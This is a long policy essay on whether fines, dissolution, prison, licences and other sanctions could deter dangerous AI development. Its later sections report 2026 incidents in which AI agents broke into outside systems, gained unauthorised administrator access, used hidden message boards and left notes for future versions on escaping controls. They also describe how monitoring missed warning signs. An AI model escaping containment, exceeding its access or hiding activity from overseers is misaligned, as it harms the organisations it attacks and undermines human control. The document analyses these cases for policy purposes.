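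Courts can also ban people from running companies. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a judge to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Britain can disqualify unfit directors from managing any company for up to 15 years. Settlements are often milder. Under a 2018 settlement over misleading tweets about taking Tesla private, Elon Musk gave up the company's chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive.

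The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would go much further, with prison terms of up to 20 years. In their summary, they call this similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It matches the maximum for helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme, but is milder than the closest comparison, the minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority.

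The maximum is the same for wilfully violating export controls, a risk that Anthropic's managers faced when the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June. The order was clear, so they could be sure that ignoring it would count as wilful. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, an engineer might have to guess whether a model still in training would turn out to have a forbidden ability.

A president can also pardon federal crimes. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain controls against money laundering and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in October 2025. A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, so an executive with political allies in Washington might worry more about a state prosecutor.

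### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. The investigation is separate from the civil suit he filed in June.

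Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI aided the crime. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that under state law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to hurt themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and charts showing who its managers were.

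WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats* calls the investigation "legally untested". The main difficulty is intent, because in Florida a person who aids a crime must generally intend that it happen, and it is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting. Evidence that employees had read the conversations and ignored an obvious threat would strengthen the case, but it might still show carelessness rather than intent.

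Uthmeier seems to see the problem, because in September he asked for a law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that it would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes the system. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that Florida could suspend a company's business in the state. The law could not apply to the university shooting, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was not a crime at the time.

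He also acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars" (WLRN, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026) and said his office was examining how much executives knew. No charges against OpenAI or its managers seem to have become public by early December.

### France's investigation of Musk and Grok

The French investigation is further along. It began with complaints about X's algorithms and grew to include Grok, which had posted Holocaust denial and made sexual images of women and children. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

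On 7 May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X Corp and the xAI companies under formal investigation. Formal investigation requires serious evidence against a suspect, but the judges can still drop the case without a trial. If the suspects do not come to court, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

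They do not seem to have taken that step against Musk. In *Elon Musk*, Noude (2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for it in late August, in a forthcoming book. X has called the investigation politically motivated, and that complaint is easier to believe when a prosecutor campaigns against a suspect in a book.

France would find it hard to bring Musk to trial while he stays in the United States. Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and Holocaust denial is legal in America. Sexual images of children are illegal there, but prosecutors would still have to connect Musk personally to what Grok produced. A warrant could still make travel to Europe risky for him. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris.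 Judges placed him under formal investigation and barred him from leaving France for months. Within weeks of the arrest, Telegram said it would give the authorities more information about users suspected of crimes.

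## Do severe sanctions deter companies?

Sanctions deter some corporate crime, but there is little evidence that harsh ones work better than mild ones. An offence can be so profitable and so hard to detect that no fine the company could pay would outweigh the expected gain. Studies of real companies give more support to inspections, and to combining several kinds of enforcement, than to punishment alone. Hardly any of these studies cover sanctions as severe as dissolution.

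### The expected sanction

The standard theory comes from an economist, Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if it promises more than they could get by using their time and money in another way. For a company that cares only about money, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, this gives a simple rule. The threat of a sanction deters the company if

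p × S > G

where G is what the company would gain from the offence, p is the probability that it will suffer the sanction, and S is the size of the sanction. The left-hand side is the expected sanction. If an offence would earn a company $10 billion and the probability of a sanction is 10 percent, the sanction has to exceed $100 billion.

### Penalties no company can pay

Suppose the company is worth only $60 billion, including the $10 billion gain. A court cannot take more than the company is worth, so raising the fine to $1 trillion would change nothing. With a 10% chance of being fined, the expected sanction is at most $6 billion, and the offence is still profitable. A fine could deter this company only if the chance of being fined were above one in six.

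Coffee (1981), a law professor, called this problem the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn*. Borrowing does little to solve it, because banks hesitate to lend to a company that has just been convicted and faces more lawsuits. Coffee thought the trap was worst for safety and environmental offences, which one company can hide by itself. Price-fixing is more likely to be discovered because many competitors have to keep it secret.

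The trap does not apply to every offence. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in a 2024 article that about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose collapse brought those companies extra scrutiny and exposed old frauds. If every exposed fraud led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed three times the gain, or $30 billion in the example, which the company could pay. But not every exposed fraud is punished, so the probability of a sanction is lower than a third.

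Making a penalty harsher can also make it less likely to be imposed. Coffee points out that a very large fine hurts stockholders, lenders, workers who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices, and that judges know this. After a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. Between 1967 and 1970 the maximum fine for such offences was $50,000 per count, and the Justice Department asked for it in fewer than a third of the cases it won. As an invented example, a judge might be 20 percent likely to impose a $5 billion fine but only 2 percent likely to impose a $40 billion one. The expected sanction would then be $1 billion for the smaller fine and $800 million for the larger, so the smaller fine would deter more.

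Accidents raise a similar difficulty, the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

The problem is smaller if a company can escape liability completely by taking proper care. Suppose a $500 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The measure would be worth $5 billion to society. Under strict liability, a company worth $60 billion would lose all of it in a disaster, even if it had been careful. The measure would reduce the company's expected loss from $600 million to $300 million, saving it less than the measure costs. If the company were liable only for negligence,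 and the measure counted as proper care, its expected loss would fall from $600 million to zero, saving it more than the measure costs. But this works only if a court can tell what proper care is.

Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause also have less reason to insure against it, since part of the premium covers losses they would never have to pay. Legislators can require them to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that both requirements can reduce risk but may shut out companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is.

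There is some direct evidence that companies respond to limits on their liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court strengthened parent companies' protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in 2021 that the affected subsidiaries then released 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution, apparently because they invested less in controlling it.

### Closure, exclusion and prison

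If a fine large enough to deter a company is more than the company can pay, the government could threaten a different penalty. In *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Ramirez (2005) proposes a corporate death penalty because the United States has struggled to punish companies that repeatedly break the law. Ramirez compares it to the long prison terms that some US states give repeat offenders, and argues that the government may have to "kill" a few corporations to deter the rest.

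Closing a company does not avoid the trap, because stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. In the example, closure costs them at most $60 billion, the same as a ruinous fine. Dissolution could cost them less, since they would keep anything left after the company paid its debts. If they received $25 billion, they would lose $35 billion, and a 10 percent chance of that loss is an expected sanction of only $3.5 billion. Exclusion from public contracts costs even less unless the company depends on the government. Apart from deterrence, closure can still stop a company from offending again.

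A less destructive idea is Coffee's "equity fine", which a company pays by issuing new shares to a fund for victims of crime. A company worth $60 billion with only $5 billion in cash could still pay a $20 billion fine by giving the fund a third of its shares, and its workers would keep their jobs. A court could therefore fine a company up to its whole value without closing it, but could not take more than that.

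All these sanctions fall on the company, but managers decide whether to break the law. Coffee imagines a manager who has a 50 percent chance of losing their job if they miss a profit target. Breaking the law would let them meet the target, with a 40 percent chance that the company gets caught. The offence may appeal to the manager even if it is a very bad risk for the company. Coffee was describing large companies of the 1970s, where head office set the targets and middle managers had to find a way to meet them. When founders own many of the shares and make the major decisions, a sanction on the company hurts the people in charge more directly.

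Prison can punish those people whatever the company is worth. But prosecutors have to prove individual guilt, and they charge individuals in only a minority of the cases they settle with companies. Coffee (2022) suggests imposing non-criminal sanctions on the whole senior management of a convicted company, arguing that a criminal sentence already penalizes all the stockholders. Prosecutors would not have to show which manager knew what. But managers who had objected to the offence would be sanctioned too, and every senior manager would have a reason to help conceal it.

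### The enforcement pyramid

A very severe sanction may be more useful as a last resort than as the normal punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, describe an "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator becomes tougher only if a company refuses to cooperate. Their example has six steps:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the company's licence
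6. permanent loss of the licence

Most cases should end at the first step, because the company can see that resisting further would lead to harsher steps. If it starts to comply, the regulator becomes cooperative again. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with only the last step has little power. A broadcasting authority whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will not do so for an ordinary offence, and the station knows it. This is also why, in the earlier example, an order to withdraw one model deterred the developer when the threat of closure did not.

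They also warn that too much punishment can backfire. Many of the executives whom Braithwaite interviewed said they obeyed the law because they thought it was right, and treating such people as criminals may destroy their goodwill. Some of those executives surely exaggerated their good motives, but researchers also saw nursing homes agree to costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone.

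Ayres and Braithwaite support the pyramid with a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig, but almost never used them and relied on persuasion instead. The study could not show that these regulators achieved more than the others.

Better evidence comes from American air-pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face higher fines and closer scrutiny. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated in 2020 that without this escalation, and with fines held constant, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher. The estimate comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, not from an experiment, and it concerns higher fines rather than closure.

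The main objection to the pyramid is that companies may stop believing in a sanction that nobody uses. British water-pollution inspectors in the 1980s made prosecution sound terrible although the usual fines were tiny, so a company willing to go to court could have shown that the threat was weak. In 1987 the chairman of Australia's broadcasting regulator called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its powers. Ayres and Braithwaite wonder whether broadcasters then began to doubt the strong powers it still had.

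They suggest that a regulator could restore its reputation by severely punishing one powerful company in a famous case. Losing such a case would damage its reputation further. A regulator that has never used its strongest sanction may also find that the law is untested and that its staff have no experience of applying it. The unused sanction may still be working if companies routinely obey warnings and pay small fines, but it probably isn't if they ignore them.

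### What the studies found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest survey of the evidence and covers research found up to the summer of 2012. It identifies 265 eligible studies and combines the usable results into 25 average effects. Sixteen of these pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

The table gives some of their results for companies. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means the measure was associated with less offending.

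| Measure | Results combined | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

In the results that measured correlations, only the combination of measures had a clear effect, and it was small. The correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Regulatory policy had a significant effect in eight other results, which compared groups of companies, so the answer depends partly on the method.

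These results leave open whether punishment deters companies. The interval for punitive sanctions includes both no effect and a modest benefit. Regulators also tend to punish the worst offenders, so punished companies can look worse than others even if punishment improved them. But Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages. They also note that corporate fines are often smaller than the harm done, so the studies provide little evidence about severe penalties.

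*What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, used 80 results from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. Combined measures consistently reduced offending. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study.

### Is certainty more important than severity?

In Becker's formula, doubling the probability of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size. Yet Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe probability matters more. One possible reason is that some offenders like to gamble. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion and a 50 percent chance of losing $200 million both have an expected cost of $100 million, but a gambler would be more willing to take the 1 percent chance. The smaller penalty is also easier to collect, and a judge is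 more likely to impose it.

*In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016), a commentary on Schell-Busey and colleagues' results, concludes that more frequent inspections seem particularly important because they make detection more likely. The best experimental support comes from workplace safety. In 2012, David Levine and colleagues compared 409 Californian workplaces that officials had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones they had not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards, although both groups were subject to the same legal penalties.

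More inspections do not always help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for a random group of factories to receive twice as many pollution inspections, and reported in 2018 that compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors had to assign the extra visits at random, and those visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones inspectors chose themselves. An inspection seems to deter a company only if it is likely to find a serious offence and lead to a penalty.

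### Share prices and reputation

A company can lose far more from the news of an offence than from the legal penalty. In a 2008 study, Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the researchers estimated that the reputational damage, measured through share prices, was more than 7.5 times as large.

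In a 2005 study of polluters, by contrast, Karpoff and other colleagues found that share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost the companies, so lost reputation can explain little of the fall. This is probably because investors and customers avoid a company that has cheated them, but pollution often harms people who are neither. A company whose product mainly endangers strangers may likewise lose little beyond its legal penalties.

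Share prices also reflect only what investors expect, not whether managers behave better. Matthew Johnson studied behaviour more directly in a 2020 paper on press releases by the US workplace-safety agency. When the agency publicised one workplace's violations, other workplaces improved their compliance, and Johnson calculated that the same improvement would have required 210 extra inspections. Executives whom Braithwaite interviewed after scandals cared deeply about bad publicity, even though it had rarely hurt profits seriously.

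### Companies that offend again

Many companies break the law again after a settlement. In 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. The same year, Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin found that repeat offending among public companies was rising. The repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their size.

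This suggests, but does not prove, that settlements have cost the largest companies too little to deter them. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to break the law than a company with 200, and it might have offended even more often without the first settlement. Markoff's finding that companies usually survive a conviction also does not show that convictions deter. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare similar companies that received different punishments, which is difficult because prosecutors choose whom to punish and how.

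### Rare and very large harms

Most of this research concerns ordinary offences. In Simpson and colleagues' review, 48 percent of the results were about the environment and 30 percent were about financial offences. One result (0.6 percent) was about consumer safety.

Fraud and pollution are common enough for companies to see what happens to competitors that get caught, but they have no such experience with a disaster that has never happened. A disaster would also be hard to hide, so the probability of a sanction depends mainly on whether one occurs. If a company worth $60 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster and would certainly lose everything afterwards, its expected loss is only $60 million, and a larger penalty cannot raise that figure. If the disaster would ruin the company anyway, the threat of punishment adds almost no deterrence.

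Managers may also underestimate the risk. Coffee describes experiments in which business people took greater risks in small groups than they did alone, possibly because groups are more optimistic about overcoming problems. A manager who is sure that nothing will go wrong has no reason to fear a penalty for disaster. The enforcement pyramid is also of little use if the first serious violation is the catastrophe, because the regulator cannot start with a warning letter.

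The findings on inspections apply better to AI developers, because a regulator can punish dangerous conduct before it causes harm. Suppose a company could gain $10 billion by skipping a required safety test. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching it, a sanction above $20 billion would make skipping the test unprofitable on average, and the company could pay that. With a 90 percent chance, the sanction would only have to exceed about $11 billion. But workplace inspectors enforce rules drawn from long experience of what injures people. An AI company could pass every inspection and still cause a new kind of disaster if nobody knows which tests would prevent it.

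## Could the threat of sanctions deter dangerous AI development?

Sanctions could deter some dangerous AI development, but today's sanctions are poorly targeted at it. The fastest ones restrict who can buy or use a model, while the worst known accidents of 2026 happened inside companies during tests. After those accidents, officials could only ask questions and sue. Sanctions would deter more if they applied to the risky conduct itself, took effect within weeks and did little harm to the public.

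### Why a government might hold back

Freezing or closing a frontier developer would hurt innocent customers, employees and investors, as well as the cloud companies and chip makers that had invested in serving the developer. The official who ordered it would take the blame for the harm and get little credit for preventing a disaster that never happened. The government might also need the developer's models. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos only weeks after the Pentagon had excluded the company.

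Large banks have benefited from similar worries. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. According to a 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee, some Justice Department lawyers wanted to prosecute, but their superiors overruled them because they feared the effect on the financial system. Britain's finance minister had also written to American officials about the case. HSBC paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement.

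Another reason to hold back is that a freeze on American developers would help Chinese ones. President Trump made a similar argument in February 2025 when he paused enforcement of the criminal ban on bribing foreign officials, saying that it put American companies at a disadvantage.

Foreign relations can also cut a sanction short. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE halted its main operations within four weeks. Trump then intervened, saying he was working with President Xi Jinping to save the company. The department lifted the ban in July, three months after imposing it, once ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its leaders and put another $400 million in escrow.

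States also worry that companies will leave. SpaceX moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Moving a laboratory is much harder than moving a charter, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

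Court delays weaken the threat further. An attorney general may leave office before a contested case reaches trial, so a developer can hope for a more lenient successor. In Boeing's case, a new administration dropped the demand for a guilty plea.

Still, the US government imposed two severe sanctions on Anthropic, a leading developer, in 2026: the Pentagon's exclusion of the company and the June export-control order. Neither stopped Anthropic from developing models, and the government withdrew the export order after eighteen days. Officials therefore seem willing to use sanctions that are partial or easy to reverse, but there is no comparable evidence that they would close a developer.

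### What followed the accidents of 2026

AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026. The table lists the main known cases and what officials had done about them by early December.

| Incident | Official response | Sanction so far |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June | A taskforce, a review and plans for an AI safety law in 2027 | None known |
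| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July and entered other outside systems | State subpoenas, California's lawsuit, and inquiries by the FTC and the European Commission | None known |
| OpenAI agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI | Included in California's lawsuit | None known |
| An Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations | Inquiries by the FTC and the Commission | None known |
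| Meta's AI systems broke into places they should not have entered | No public action known | None known |
| Anthropic used government systems in a way that officials called "fraudulent" | A federal mandate for all developers to report and fix incidents immediately | None known |

The American inquiries are serious. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each and planned to make senior executives testify (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But a subpoena only produces evidence, and a company that has done nothing wrong may receive one.

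The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). OpenAI could point out that the act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission could answer that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, and that OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling or about to sell.

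Five months is a short time for an investigation, so the last column is weak evidence of what regulators will eventually do. Still, in June the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release, over a jailbreak that by Anthropic's account revealed only minor vulnerabilities, whereas actual break-ins by OpenAI's agents led to letters and lawsuits. One reason for the difference is that no official had clear legal power to stop OpenAI's tests themselves, though the department could have barred the company's foreign staff from the models involved.

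OpenAI changed its behaviour without being sanctioned. It announced stronger monitoring of its development work, according to Gizmodo, and later paused training of its most capable models. This suggests that public pressure and the prospect of lawsuits matter to the company, although the attack alone may have frightened its managers into making these changes. The changes also came after the failure, so they do not show that such pressure can prevent one. The same laws were in force before July, and they did not make OpenAI contain its agents properly.

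### Two developers in a race

Suppose two equally matched developers are racing to release a new kind of model, and the first will earn an extra $40 billion. Each has to decide whether to spend three months checking that the model cannot escape from its test environment. If both run the check, or both skip it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one skips it, its chance rises to 70 percent and the other's falls to 30. All the numbers are invented.

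Whatever its competitor does, a developer that skips the check raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth $8 billion. So both skip it, and each still has a 50 percent chance, but their models are now unchecked. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a more general race of this kind. In that model, the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take risks to catch up.

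Now suppose a regulator threatens a $20 billion fine for skipping the check. A fine that arrives later hurts less, because a fast-growing company can put the money to profitable use in the meantime. If the company discounts future costs by 20 percent a year, the fine deters it when

p × $20 billion / 1.2ᵗ > 0.2 × V

where p is the chance that the regulator detects the offence and imposes the fine, t is the delay in years, and V is the prize.

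| Prize for being first | Chance of a fine | Delay | Gain from skipping | Expected fine, in today's money | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 50% | None | $8 billion | $10 billion | Runs the check |
| $40 billion | 50% | 3 years | $8 billion | $5.8 billion | Skips it |
| $40 billion | 20% | None | $8 billion | $4 billion | Skips it |
| $40 billion | 90% | 3 years | $8 billion | $10.4 billion | Runs the check |
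| $100 billion | 90% | None | $20 billion | $18 billion | Skips it |

A three-year delay cuts the expected fine by more than 40 percent. Better detection can make up for that, but the problem in the last row is harder to fix because the regulator does not control the prize. Some people in the industry expect the winner of the race to earn trillions of dollars. Others think their own company is more careful than its competitors, so the world will be safer if it wins. A manager who believes that will not let a competitor win to avoid a fine.

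A sanction measured in time avoids this difficulty. Suppose a developer's competitor runs a required check. The developer has a 50 percent chance of winning if it runs the check too, and a 70 percent chance if it skips the check and isn't caught. If the regulator catches it, it must stop work for long enough to cut its chance to 10 percent. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, a developer that skips the check wins only 40 percent of the time, so it does better to run the check. That holds whether the prize is $40 billion or $40 trillion, because the sanction reduces the developer's chance of winning it.

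The pause deters the developer if the chance of detection is above one in three. If the competitor is in a country that allows it to skip the check, the chance has to be above one in two. The regulator also has to detect the skipped check before the race is over, since a pause ordered three years later would take nothing from the winner.

Developers might even welcome an enforceable rule, because if both run the check, each keeps its 50 percent chance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a federal AI bill that Congress has not passed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law. This support fits the example, but large companies may also favour rules because small competitors would struggle to meet them.

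### Sanctions before a catastrophe

In the same race, suppose that skipping the check adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out the developer's entire value of $300 billion. The developer's expected loss is $300 million, far below the $8 billion it stands to gain. A $20 billion fine for skipping the check, with a 50 percent chance of prompt detection, has an expected cost of $10 billion, which is more than the gain. Although the fine is smaller than the loss in a catastrophe, its expected cost is more than 30 times as high because the regulator can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe.

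Sanctions have to come before the harm. Harsher punishment afterwards would hardly help, because the company would have nothing left to pay with and there might be no working court to punish its managers.

The law punishes drunk driving whether or not the driver hits anyone, so police can make an arrest before anyone is hurt. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a sanction for skipping a required test, using a weak test environment, ignoring an alarm or hiding an AI system's escape.

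Such rules also punish conduct that would have turned out to be harmless, and they can make developers spend time on the wrong tests. For drunk driving, decades of crash records link a measurable blood-alcohol level to the risk of a crash. Nobody has similar records for AI, so early rules would have to cover simple precautions that most experts accept, such as testing a model's hacking skills on computers disconnected from the internet.

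American law contains few rules of this kind for AI developers. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, he said that companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But no AI statute imposes that duty in such general terms, so Bonta has to persuade a judge that broad laws on nuisance and unfair competition impose it.

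### Why risky conduct is hard to see

A skipped test leaves no trace outside the company. A data centre looks much the same, and uses the same chips and electricity, whether or not the model it is training is carefully monitored. Charlotte Stix and colleagues warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers could use their most advanced systems internally for long periods with little outside knowledge or oversight.

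Even the victim of an attack may not know who is responsible. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network but could not tell which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The public learned this from OpenAI's announcement.

The Australian break-in stayed hidden for longer. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day later, and the news took nine days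 to reach the prime minister's office.

Managers may not recognise a warning. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face came about two weeks later. Even with full access to the records, a regulator would have struggled to tell in June whether the decision to continue was reckless or an ordinary mistake.

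Records can also be misleading or incomplete because AI agents may interfere with them. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve notes in which an agent told future versions how to escape the company's controls, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Employees could supply some of the missing information, but California accuses OpenAI of discouraging them from raising safety concerns.

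Nobody can calculate the chance of detection from the known cases, because the undetected ones aren't counted. But OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times shows that outsiders miss many cases. NPR reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than independent researchers had found. OpenAI might argue that some of these events were too minor to disclose.

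### Licences and temporary suspension

Without a licensing requirement, a regulator who wants to stop a developer must go to court and prove a case. If the law required a licence to train very capable models, the developer would have to show that it was fit to hold one, and the regulator could suspend the licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licences of this kind, and the superintelligence bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would require federal charters.

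Boeing's history shows the advantage of licensing. Prosecutors never obtained a conviction over the 737 MAX, but the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than its fines. After a panel blew out in January 2024, the regulator also limited production to 38 aircraft a month for well over a year. Boeing survived both measures. But a licensing authority can be too close to the companies it supervises. The regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and it grounded the 737 MAX only after most other countries had.

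A suspension can also be designed to spare customers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing until it repaired its controls, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Customers kept their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could leave the limit in place until June 2025 without causing a crisis. A similar order could let an AI developer keep selling its current models but forbid it to train a more capable one. The developer would then fall behind its competitors, which is what it most wants to avoid.

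Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. A developer that lost its certificate could stay open but would face those lawsuits again. That would matter little to a developer if the main danger came from its own tests rather than from customers.

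### Automatic triggers

Legislators could also take the decision away from the regulator. For example, a statute might suspend all tests of hacking skills at a company for 30 days after any agent escaped. The developer could then not count on the regulator being reluctant to act.

Even under an automatic rule, somebody has to decide whether the triggering event has happened. A drug company convicted of health-care fraud automatically loses its right to sell to federal health programmes, so prosecutors let Pfizer's subsidiary plead guilty in place of the whole company. An automatic rule for AI could leave the decision to the developer's own staff, who would have a strong reason to call an AI's escape a minor fault. Triggers therefore work best when an outsider can observe the event, such as a break-in at another company or a missed deadline for a report.

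### Personal liability

A government can punish one executive without taking a service away from millions of people, which makes the threat easier to carry out. Florida's attorney general is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" (Florida Attorney General), but the state still has to connect Altman's own decisions to the harm.

A signed certificate would make prosecution easier. After the Enron scandal, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. An AI law could require a named executive to certify that the company had run specified tests before each training run or release. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, but not that it led to a disaster. They have rarely convicted anyone under the financial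 rule, so the main benefit might be that executives ask more questions before they sign. Unless the law specified who had to sign, a company could also have a junior employee sign and take the blame.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A developer that posts a bond hands over money before it starts work, and the government keeps the money if the developer breaks the rules. The developer then has to sue to recover the money, so it no longer benefits from delay in court. ZTE's $400 million in escrow worked this way, and American coal companies must post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. However, states accepted promises instead of bonds from some of the largest coal companies, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

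To deter a developer in the race example, the bond would have to exceed $16 billion if the chance of detection was 50 percent. A bond that large would tie up money the developer might otherwise spend on safety, and smaller companies could not afford it.

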